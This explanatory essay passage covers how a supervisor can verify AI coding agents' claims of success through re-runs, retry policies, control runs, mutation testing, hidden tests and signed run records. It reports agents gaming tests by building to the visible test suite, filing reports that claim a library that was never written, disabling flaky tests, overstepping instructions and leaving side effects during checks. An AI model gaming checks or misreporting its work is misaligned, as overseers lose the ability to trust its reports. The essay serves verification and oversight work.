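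Rare failures are hard to find by repetition. The flaky tests that Kim and colleagues found had a median failure probability of 9 in 10,000. At that rate, a supervisor would need about 3,300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

A test's result can also depend on the machine that runs it. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, took 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had confirmed as flaky and ran each 200 times on different hardware, with half of the runs under artificial load. Fewer than half of the tests gave mixed results. One test sleeps for a second and checks that a timer agrees to within a hundredth of a second. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine and failed 6 of 100 under load.

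A large suite fails at random more often than any single test in it. If 50 tests each fail at random once in 1,000 runs, independently of one another, all 50 pass with probability 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951, so about 4.9 per cent of suite runs contain at least one false failure.

The assumption that flaky tests fail independently is a strong one. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, reanalysed 10,000 runs of the tests in each of 24 Java projects and found that 75 per cent of the 810 flaky tests tended to fail in groups, which averaged 13.5 tests. The main causes were network trouble and unstable outside services. If the 50 tests always failed together, they would spoil only 0.1 per cent of runs, but each spoiled run would look like a serious fault.

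It helps if the command runs only the tests relevant to the claim. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks because the grader required a whole test file to pass, so one unrelated or flaky test could make a correct patch fail. The date-parser record has the same weakness on a small scale, since it requires all twelve tests to pass.

### What the error rates imply

A check with a low error rate can still produce many wrong refutations if most claims are true. Suppose, for illustration, that agents submit 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. A single re-run refutes 90 per cent of the false claims and, because of flaky tests and similar trouble, 5 per cent of the true ones.

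| | Refuted | Confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True claims | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The supervisor is right about 180 of the 220 claims it refutes, or 82 per cent. Of the 780 it confirms, 20 are false, so someone who accepts only confirmed claims is wrong 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for someone who accepts every claim.

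As agents improve and make fewer false claims, a larger share of refutations are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same check would refute 18 of them along with 49 true ones, so almost three in four refutations would be wrong.

### Comparing retry policies

One remedy is to require two failures before refuting a claim. If failures on true claims are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and wrong refutations fall from 40 to 2. A false claim that fails every time, such as one whose commit is missing a required file, is still refuted.

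This improvement makes real but intermittent faults harder to detect. Suppose the new parser uses two threads that race to fill a table of month lengths, and as a result it rejects 29 February half the time. A single run has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the fault. Requiring two failures in a row lowers that chance to 25 per cent.

The next table compares several policies on the 800 true claims and on this intermittent fault.

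| Policy | True claims refuted | True claims undetermined | Chance of confirming the intermittent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 40 | 0 | 50% |
| After a failure, run once more and accept a pass | 2 | 0 | 75% |
| After a failure, run up to five more times and accept any pass | Fewer than 1 | 0 | 98% |
| Majority of three runs | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Three runs, any failure refutes | 114 | 0 | 12.5% |
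| After a failure, run once more and call a mixed result undetermined | 2 | 38 | 50% |
| Three runs, any mixed result is undetermined | Fewer than 1 | 114 | 12.5% |

Rerunning the command until it passes is the worst policy for catching the fault, and probably a common one. Ge and Zhang found 10,406 flaky builds that changed their outcome only after more than one rerun, and some needed 20. Jarmak warns that a system that retries until it gets a pass, without recording the attempts, fills up with work that passed by luck. She gives every attempt its own identifier, so a pass on the fourth try can be distinguished from a pass on the first.

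For the date parser, a sensible default is to rerun a command that fails and record "undetermined" if the two results differ. This leaves 38 true claims undetermined, and someone has to review them. Where an intermittent fault would be costly, as in a payment system, running every claim's command three times is worth the extra time and the additional undetermined claims.

The number of runs doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies, uses the sequential probability ratio test, which updates how strongly the results favour one explanation over another after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a sound parser fails 5 per cent of runs and a faulty one fails 50 per cent. Each failure is then ten times as likely with the faulty parser, and each pass is 1.9 times as likely with the sound one. If the supervisor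 stops at 20 to 1, two failures in a row are enough to refute the claim that the parser is sound (100 to 1), but confirming it takes five passes in a row (about 25 to 1).

Repeats are also useful on code known to be correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for tests that failed with an agent's patch but passed with the reference solution, then ran each one 20 more times with the reference solution to weed out flaky tests. Twenty runs have a 64 per cent chance of exposing a test that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only a 2 per cent chance if it fails once in 1,000 runs.

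### When repeated runs share a cause

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. If half of the 40 wrong refutations came from a host fault that lasted through both runs, a second run would leave about 20 of them rather than 2.

Such lasting causes do occur. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) reports that SAP re-runs failing tests of its HANA database three times on the same code, and that problems outside the tests affected roughly 10 per cent of builds in July 2021. The researchers excluded those builds by keeping only large ones in which at least 99 per cent of tests had passed. A supervisor can use a similar signal across projects: if many unrelated claims fail within the same hour, the machinery is probably at fault, and the verdicts should be "undetermined" until someone has investigated. The signal doesn't work within one project, because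 a single mistake in the parser can make all twelve date tests fail.

Ding and colleagues show more clearly that repeated runs on one machine can agree with each other without proving an archived result wrong. In 23 of their 1,929 cases, the archived result disagreed with all six new runs. They attributed 16 of these disagreements to either a revised list of required tests or a test that needed the internet. The other seven, all from one Django task, had no known cause and disappeared when the researchers used a second host. The researchers don't claim to know which result was correct.

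Repetition can't correct a systematic mistake in the environment either. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues supplied only the packages that the reference solution needed. Six of 15 previously accepted patches failed all three runs, and all six passed all three once the packages they needed were available. The researchers had picked tasks where this was likely, so the share doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary projects. A second attempt should therefore use a fresh container and, if possible, another machine, and someone should read the error message before trusting a unanimous failure.

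### Ten "PASS" claims

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, show how hard it can be to sort real claims into the three verdicts. They run AITRAP, a platform where 19 AI agents solve problems and one account announces repairs to the platform's code. From 179 announcements, they extracted ten claims that a specific change had been made to a specific file, then searched the code for each change, such as a guard against malicious web addresses.

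Six changes were in the named file and four failed the check, which gives the paper's headline failure rate of 40 per cent. The four failures differ a great deal:

| Claimed file | What Lei and Lei found | Verdict under the rule above |
|---|---|---|
| `mention_service.py` | The change is in `admin.py` | Refuted as written |
| `webhook_delivery.py` | The change is in `webhook_probe.py` | Refuted as written |
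| `database.py` | The change is in a file of that name, in a directory outside the search | Undetermined |
| `config.py` | The text is in that file, and the recorded failure rests on a condition nobody wrote down | Undetermined |

The code wasn't entirely missing in any of the four cases. The two wrong file names matter to anyone who follows the announcement, but they don't show that the defects remain. Lei and Lei acknowledge that they can't tell whether the repair went into the wrong place or the announcement gave the wrong name. The check for `database.py` failed because of where they looked. They label their own result for `config.py` "not reproducible", so that check needs to be verified before anyone concludes that the claim is false.

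One of their other tests has a flaw that a supervisor should avoid. It requires the file's modification time to be no earlier than the announcement, so an agent that repairs a file, checks it and then announces the repair would fail despite behaving properly. Three claims failed this test. Comparing the contents of two commits would have been more informative than comparing times.

The study covers ten claims on one platform, and its success rate of six in ten has a 95 per cent interval of 26 to 88 per cent. The authors checked their own system, and they disclose that the human author operates the announcing account, so the claims may be weak evidence about autonomous agents. They also inspected the code without running it, so the six successes show that the expected text is in the right file, but a guard could be there and never run.

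## What a matching result proves

For the date parser, "confirmed" means that `pytest tests/test_parse_date.py -q` printed "12 passed" and exited with 0 on commit 4e1c9a7. The user wants to know whether `parse_date` now accepts 29 February in leap years. Getting from the verdict to that conclusion takes three premises:

1. The command ran on the files named in the claim record.
2. The result matched the prediction.
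3. The command would have given a different result if the claim had been false.

If all three are true, the claim is true. A re-run establishes only the first two. The third is about a situation that didn't arise, so the supervisor can't settle it by re-running the command on the same files.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), which proposes a protocol for checkable messages between AI agents, lists commands for which the third premise clearly fails. `go test -run NONE` runs only the Go tests with "NONE" in their names. It normally finds none and exits with 0, whatever the code does. `mvn test -DskipTests` runs Maven, a build tool for Java, with the tests skipped. Counting the tests that ran would expose both commands, but not twelve passing tests about time zones.

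The third premise can also be partly true. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and re-running the commands refutes 90 per cent of those. That rate depends on the command and its tests, and the supervisor's machinery does little to raise it. If the tests caught only half of the false claims, about 12 per cent of the confirmed claims would be false, instead of 2.6 per cent.

### Five questions about independence

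A re-run can be independent of the agent in five separate ways. People often call a re-run "independent" verification, but it may be independent in only some of these ways.

| Question | Answer in a strict re-run | Risk if the agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the command? | The agent | It picks a command that passes whatever the code does |
| Who wrote the tests? | The maintainers, the agent or both | The tests repeat the agent's own misunderstanding |
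| Who built the environment? | The supervisor | An undeclared library hides a missing dependency |
| Who ran the command? | The supervisor | It misreads or invents the output |
| Who judged the result? | The supervisor, by a fixed rule | It explains away a skipped test |

The last three rows support the first two premises. How likely the third is depends on the choice of command and the tests, so an operator can spend a lot on fresh machines and strong sandboxes without making it any more likely. An acceptance contract and a trusted copy of the tests stop the agent from controlling either the command or the tests.

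Tests that are independent of the agent on all five counts can still miss a bug. If the maintainers wrote eleven date tests but none covered leap years, all eleven could pass while the parser mishandled leap years. A test also has to be able to fail because of the bug it is meant to catch, and this can be checked.

### Control runs

A control run is the same command run on the version before the agent's change. For the date parser, the supervisor checks out the parent of commit 4e1c9a7, puts the same twelve tests in place and runs pytest. The old parser rejects "2028-02-29", so the leap-year test should fail.

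| Before the change | After the change | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The leap-year test fails, 11 pass | 12 pass | The tests can tell the old parser from the new one |
| 12 pass | 12 pass | The tests don't detect the reported bug, so the pass is no evidence of a fix |
| A time-zone test fails, 11 pass | 12 pass | The change fixed something, but perhaps not the leap-year bug |
| The test file doesn't load | 12 pass | The control run failed for another reason and settles nothing |

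None of these rows changes the verdict, because the command gave the claimed result on the new version. The supervisor should add the control run's outcome to the record, so that anyone who sees "confirmed" also sees that the same tests passed before the fix.

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 historical bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run as several cooperating processes, often on different machines. Each bug comes with a reproducer, a script that tries to trigger the bug and prints PASS or FAIL. The benchmark includes a bug only after a control run in which the reproducer reports FAIL on the faulty commit and PASS once an agent has applied the documented fix.

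If a script exits with an error without printing FAIL, Yan and colleagues classify the run as a script error rather than a FAIL. They have separate categories for failed set-ups and timeouts.

Reproducers rarely met both conditions on the first attempt. An agent then had up to five rounds to make them reliable, for example by fixing random seeds, replacing timed pauses with waits for a particular event, or triggering the bug several times. Yan and colleagues dropped any bug whose reproducer was still unstable after that.

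A reproducer can also meet both conditions without testing whether the bug is fixed. It might search the source code for a line from the original fix. That search fails on the faulty version and succeeds on the fixed one, but it rejects a correct fix written differently. Yan and colleagues scan for such scripts and correct them by hand. A supervisor also has to worry that such a script will pass when an agent has added the expected line without repairing anything.

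The control run tests the third premise against only one way the claim could be false, which is that the old bug is unchanged. Suppose the agent had only added a line that returns the right date for the exact text "2028-02-29". The leap-year test would fail before the change and pass after it, but the parser would still reject 29 February 2032.

Running the tests on the old version as a control is even less useful for some claims. If an agent says it tidied the parser without changing its behaviour, the tests should pass on both versions, so a pass on the old one is uninformative. If the agent says it added a new function, tests that call the function will fail on the old version because it doesn't exist there, even if they don't check its results.

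### Planting faults

Mutation testing helps in these cases. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests still pass on a faulty copy, they can't detect that fault.

The leap-year rule is a good example because it has exceptions. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The table lists four faults and a date that would expose each one. The last column assumes that the only test of 29 February uses the year 2028.

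| Planted fault | Date that exposes it | Does the 2028 test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| No year counts as a leap year | 2028-02-29, which the parser should accept | Yes |
| Every year counts | 2027-02-29, which it should reject | No |
| Every year divisible by 4 counts | 2100-02-29, which it should reject | No |
| No century year counts | 2000-02-29, which it should accept | No |

The fault in the first row is much like the original bug, so the control run has already covered it. The test file would miss the other three faults as it stands, but adding three dates to it would catch them.

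The exercise also exposes a gap in the claim record. The record's first line would be true even of a parser that accepts 29 February in every year, because that parser does accept it in leap years. The user presumably also wants the parser to reject 29 February 2027, so the claim should include that.

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time because it needs a test run for every planted fault. This is manageable for tests that take a few seconds, but a hundred faults in a project with an hour-long suite would take a hundred hours. Some planted faults also don't change the program's behaviour. If `parse_date` builds its result with Python's date type, which rejects impossible dates, then deleting the parser's own check changes nothing, and no test can be expected to fail. A person may have to separate these harmless changes from the ones that reveal real gaps in the tests.

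### Hidden tests, and an agent that builds to them

Hidden tests are tests that the agent can't read. An agent that doesn't know which dates the tests use can't write code that handles only those dates. A supervisor who runs hidden tests is no longer re-running the agent's command, but a pass is better evidence that the code works. This protection weakens if the agent can run the hidden tests as often as it likes and see which ones fail.

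*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined what agents do with that kind of access. The researchers asked coding agents to take a data table with sortable, selectable rows, written in the web framework React, and rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. Their 222 tests operated the table in a browser. A library can't appear in a browser by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use it.

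The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The prompt for one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the prompt for the other left out that warning and some guidance on how to work.

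A score can't show whether the demo really uses the library, so Ma and colleagues also located the code for four functions (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation).

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs where the demo did some of the library's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
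| Yes, without the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

Agents without the tests built real but unfinished libraries. Agents that used the tests scored almost perfectly, but in seven of those eleven runs they put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo. In those seven, the library either lacked that behaviour or contained an unused version of it. The run that scored 161 belongs with the first group because its agent had access to the tests but never ran them.

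To confirm the finding, Ma and colleagues disabled functions in the library and reran the tests, a method close to mutation testing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. None of the twelve unused functions they disabled affected the score.

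The agents' final reports didn't mention any of this. One GPT-5.5 agent reported that it had implemented the table, including sorting, selection and resizing, but it had written only a 1,758-line file for the demo, and no library. A supervisor could re-run the 222 tests on that work, get 221 passes and have no reason to suspect that the library the user asked for didn't exist.

Ma and colleagues blame the agents, arguing that a competent engineer would have checked the library as a user would. The tests could also fairly be faulted for examining the wrong object. For the runs without test access, the researchers wrote their own small applications around each library. If they had done this for every run, the missing libraries would have lowered the scores. Both criticisms can be right, but the second is more useful to an operator, who can change the check more easily than the model.

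Eighteen runs on one task don't show how common the behaviour is. It occurred in five of six GPT-5.5 runs with test access and two of six Claude runs. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests in every run without test access but none in the runs with it, even those that used their libraries properly.

### Verifiers the agent can't look into

Spotify hides less than this from its agents, but still hides how the checks work. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that make routine changes across thousands of software components. Each agent has a tool that verifies its work, but isn't told what the tool does. The tool runs separate verifiers depending on what the project contains, such as a Maven verifier if there is a `pom.xml` file. The verifiers format, build and test the code, pick out the relevant error messages and return a short answer.

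The agent can open a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, only after all the relevant verifiers have run again and passed. It therefore doesn't choose the command, interpret the output or decide whether the work goes forward.

Spotify presents this arrangement mainly as a way to spare the agent distracting detail. The tests are part of the project, where the agent can read and edit them, so this isn't hidden testing. Some of Spotify's agents disabled flaky tests or rewrote code nobody had asked them to touch, and neither change would necessarily make a test run fail.

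Spotify considers a change that passes every automatic check but is still wrong to be its most serious kind of failure, because reviewers have trouble spotting it among thousands of others. The company added a model judge that compares the changes with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, the judge has vetoed about a quarter, usually because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the agent corrected course in half of those. Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of the vetoes were right or how many bad changes it let through.

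### Reviewers that choose their own checks

A reviewer that chooses what to run can test the third premise by trying inputs the agent never tried. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of 17 verification designs includes the completion gates and critics described earlier, give an example from a task to translate a COBOL program into Python. The agent's comparisons of the two versions all passed, and re-running them would have produced the same result. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version printed a minus sign where the COBOL version printed none.

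Zhang and colleagues also varied how the critic decided what to check. In claim-guided review, it used the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and claims. In task-first review, it used only the requirements. The figures are gains in percentage points, averaged across seven coding models.

| What the critic received besides the task | Guided by | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
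| The agent's changes | Task and claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| The agent's changes | Task alone | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| The changes and the record of the run | Task and claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| The changes and the record of the run | Task alone | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Task-first review did better in three of the four comparisons and worse in the fourth. The agent's claims may mislead a reviewer, but these differences are weak evidence of that, at only 1.0 to 2.2 points on about 30 tasks per benchmark. Results for single models vary far more. Claim-guided review of the changes raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's SWE-bench score by 13.8 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 3.4.

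The best completion gate rejected work early enough to leave time for repairs. It nearly matched the best form of review on SWE-bench but gained less on Terminal-Bench, and it cost considerably more on both. Review was cheap because the critic model was cheaper than most of the coding models, and on SWE-bench it added almost nothing to the cost. A second round of review raised the Terminal-Bench success rate from 62.7 to 65.6 per cent, and two more rounds added only half a percentage point.

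Asking an agent for more checks can also do harm. After one gate sent Kimi-K2.7-Code back to recheck a deployment task, the agent tested the deployment by publishing sample content, left the content in place and failed the task. The run without the gate passed. A supervisor that works on a fresh copy can't spoil the original this way.

The results support adding a reviewer where the tests are weak. They don't show how many false claims a supervisor would catch by re-running the agent's command, because none of the 17 designs is a plain re-run and the critic was a model running its own checks.

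### Checking the state instead of repeating the action

Some commands have side effects each time they run. If an agent offers the command that issued a $686 refund as proof of the refund, a supervisor that re-runs the command may refund the customer twice.

Agents face the same danger when a reply goes missing. The central example in *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) is a request that takes effect on the server while the agent sees only a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if nothing had happened. It should repeat the request if, and only if, the first one had no effect, but it cannot work that out from the timeout. It needs either a way to look up what happened or a guarantee that a repeated request has no further effect.

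Wang tested both remedies with three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol), keeping the task, starting state and injected fault the same within each comparison. Tools that handled repeated requests safely and had other protections reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

In the experiment on false reports, a tool announced success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. The agent could check the postcondition, the state that should hold after the action, in one version of the tools but not in the other. Over 144 matched pairs, the check reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 points (95 per cent interval 18.1 to 37.5).

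The benefit depended strongly on the model, so the average is a poor guide to the benefit for any one model. Wang suggests that some of these tools do work that certain models would otherwise do themselves. The faults were also deliberate, so the figure doesn't show how many false claims such a check would prevent in ordinary use.

A supervisor should ask for a command that reads the state. A query for the refund in the booking database is safe to repeat, and its result would be different if the refund were missing. It therefore supports the third premise much better than re-running the refund command would, even if re-running it were harmless.

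### Signed records of the original run

A query can't always replace the original run. A training run may take a week, a change to a live database may be impossible to reverse, and no one can measure last Tuesday's traffic again. In such cases, a trustworthy record of the original run may be the only evidence.

Ghosh's protocol, PCM, produces such records. The agent sends its tool calls through a signer, a separate service that logs them in a form that exposes later changes. For important calls, another trusted program runs the command and reports the result to the signer. When the agent tells someone that the tests passed, it attaches the signed log entries, and the recipient's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A result that the agent itself reported always counts as unproven, even though it appears in the same log.

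To test the protocol, Ghosh assembled 926 messages from real test runs, file changes, web requests and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies. PCM accepted 10 of the 712, while a standard protocol without such evidence accepted them all. PCM also proved 76 of the 78 honest claims that had trustworthy evidence.

In five of the 10 accepted lies, the agent cited a test suite's earlier pass, although the code had since changed and the suite had then failed. In the other five, the agent cited earlier evidence about a file that it had since overwritten. PCM's claim about tests names the command but not the version of the files, so it doesn't establish the first premise for the files the recipient has now. Recipients can refuse old evidence, and Ghosh has designed a later version that records which files the tests ran on.

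Ghosh designed both the PCM protocol and the set of lies used to test it. The set leaves out agents that truthfully report a pass from tests chosen to prove nothing, and PCM would mark such a claim as proven. PCM rejects commands that hide a failure, such as `pytest || true`, but leaves recipients to decide which test commands to accept.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different trick, attaching genuine evidence to the wrong claim. Each receipt ties an exact passage in an agent's answer to the source text it relies on, the version of that source and the ordered steps of the run. Hashes link these parts so that moving one to another receipt can be detected. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. When the researchers stored the citation and the record of the run separately, they detected only 18 per cent of swapped claims, compared with 99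 per cent for the linked version.

Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a receipt is intact from whether its evidence supports the claim. In one test, their checker rejected all 144 receipts with altered contents, but a simple rule that counts shared words accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. Those 16 claims had intact receipts, but the sources didn't support them. Likewise, a receipt for the date parser could prove that pytest printed "12 passed" without showing that any of the twelve tests involved leap years.

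Checking a saved record is much faster than repeating the work, but the two checks test different things. Hu and colleagues took 1.31 milliseconds to reload and check a record, and 16.88 seconds to run the agent again.

| Question | Re-run in a clean environment | Signed record of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Did the command give this result on these files? | Yes, for the recorded commit | Only if the record identifies the files |
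| Did the agent really make the run it described? | Not shown | Yes, if a trusted program ran the command |
| Does the result depend on leftovers in the agent's workspace? | The re-run would expose this | Not shown |
| Would the command have failed if the claim were false? | Not shown | Not shown |

If the agent had installed an undeclared date library, a signed record would accurately show twelve passes that nobody else could reproduce. But a record can reveal that an agent skipped the tests and guessed the right answer, whereas a re-run would only confirm that the answer was right.

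Both systems also require trust in whatever keeps the record. Hu and colleagues assume an honest recorder, and Ghosh acknowledges that anyone who controls the signer can produce any evidence they like. A re-run also requires trust in the supervisor, but a second supervisor can repeat it and compare the results. Nobody can re-run a refund to check it, so the operator can instead ask for a signed record that the request ran once, and then look up the refund in the booking database.
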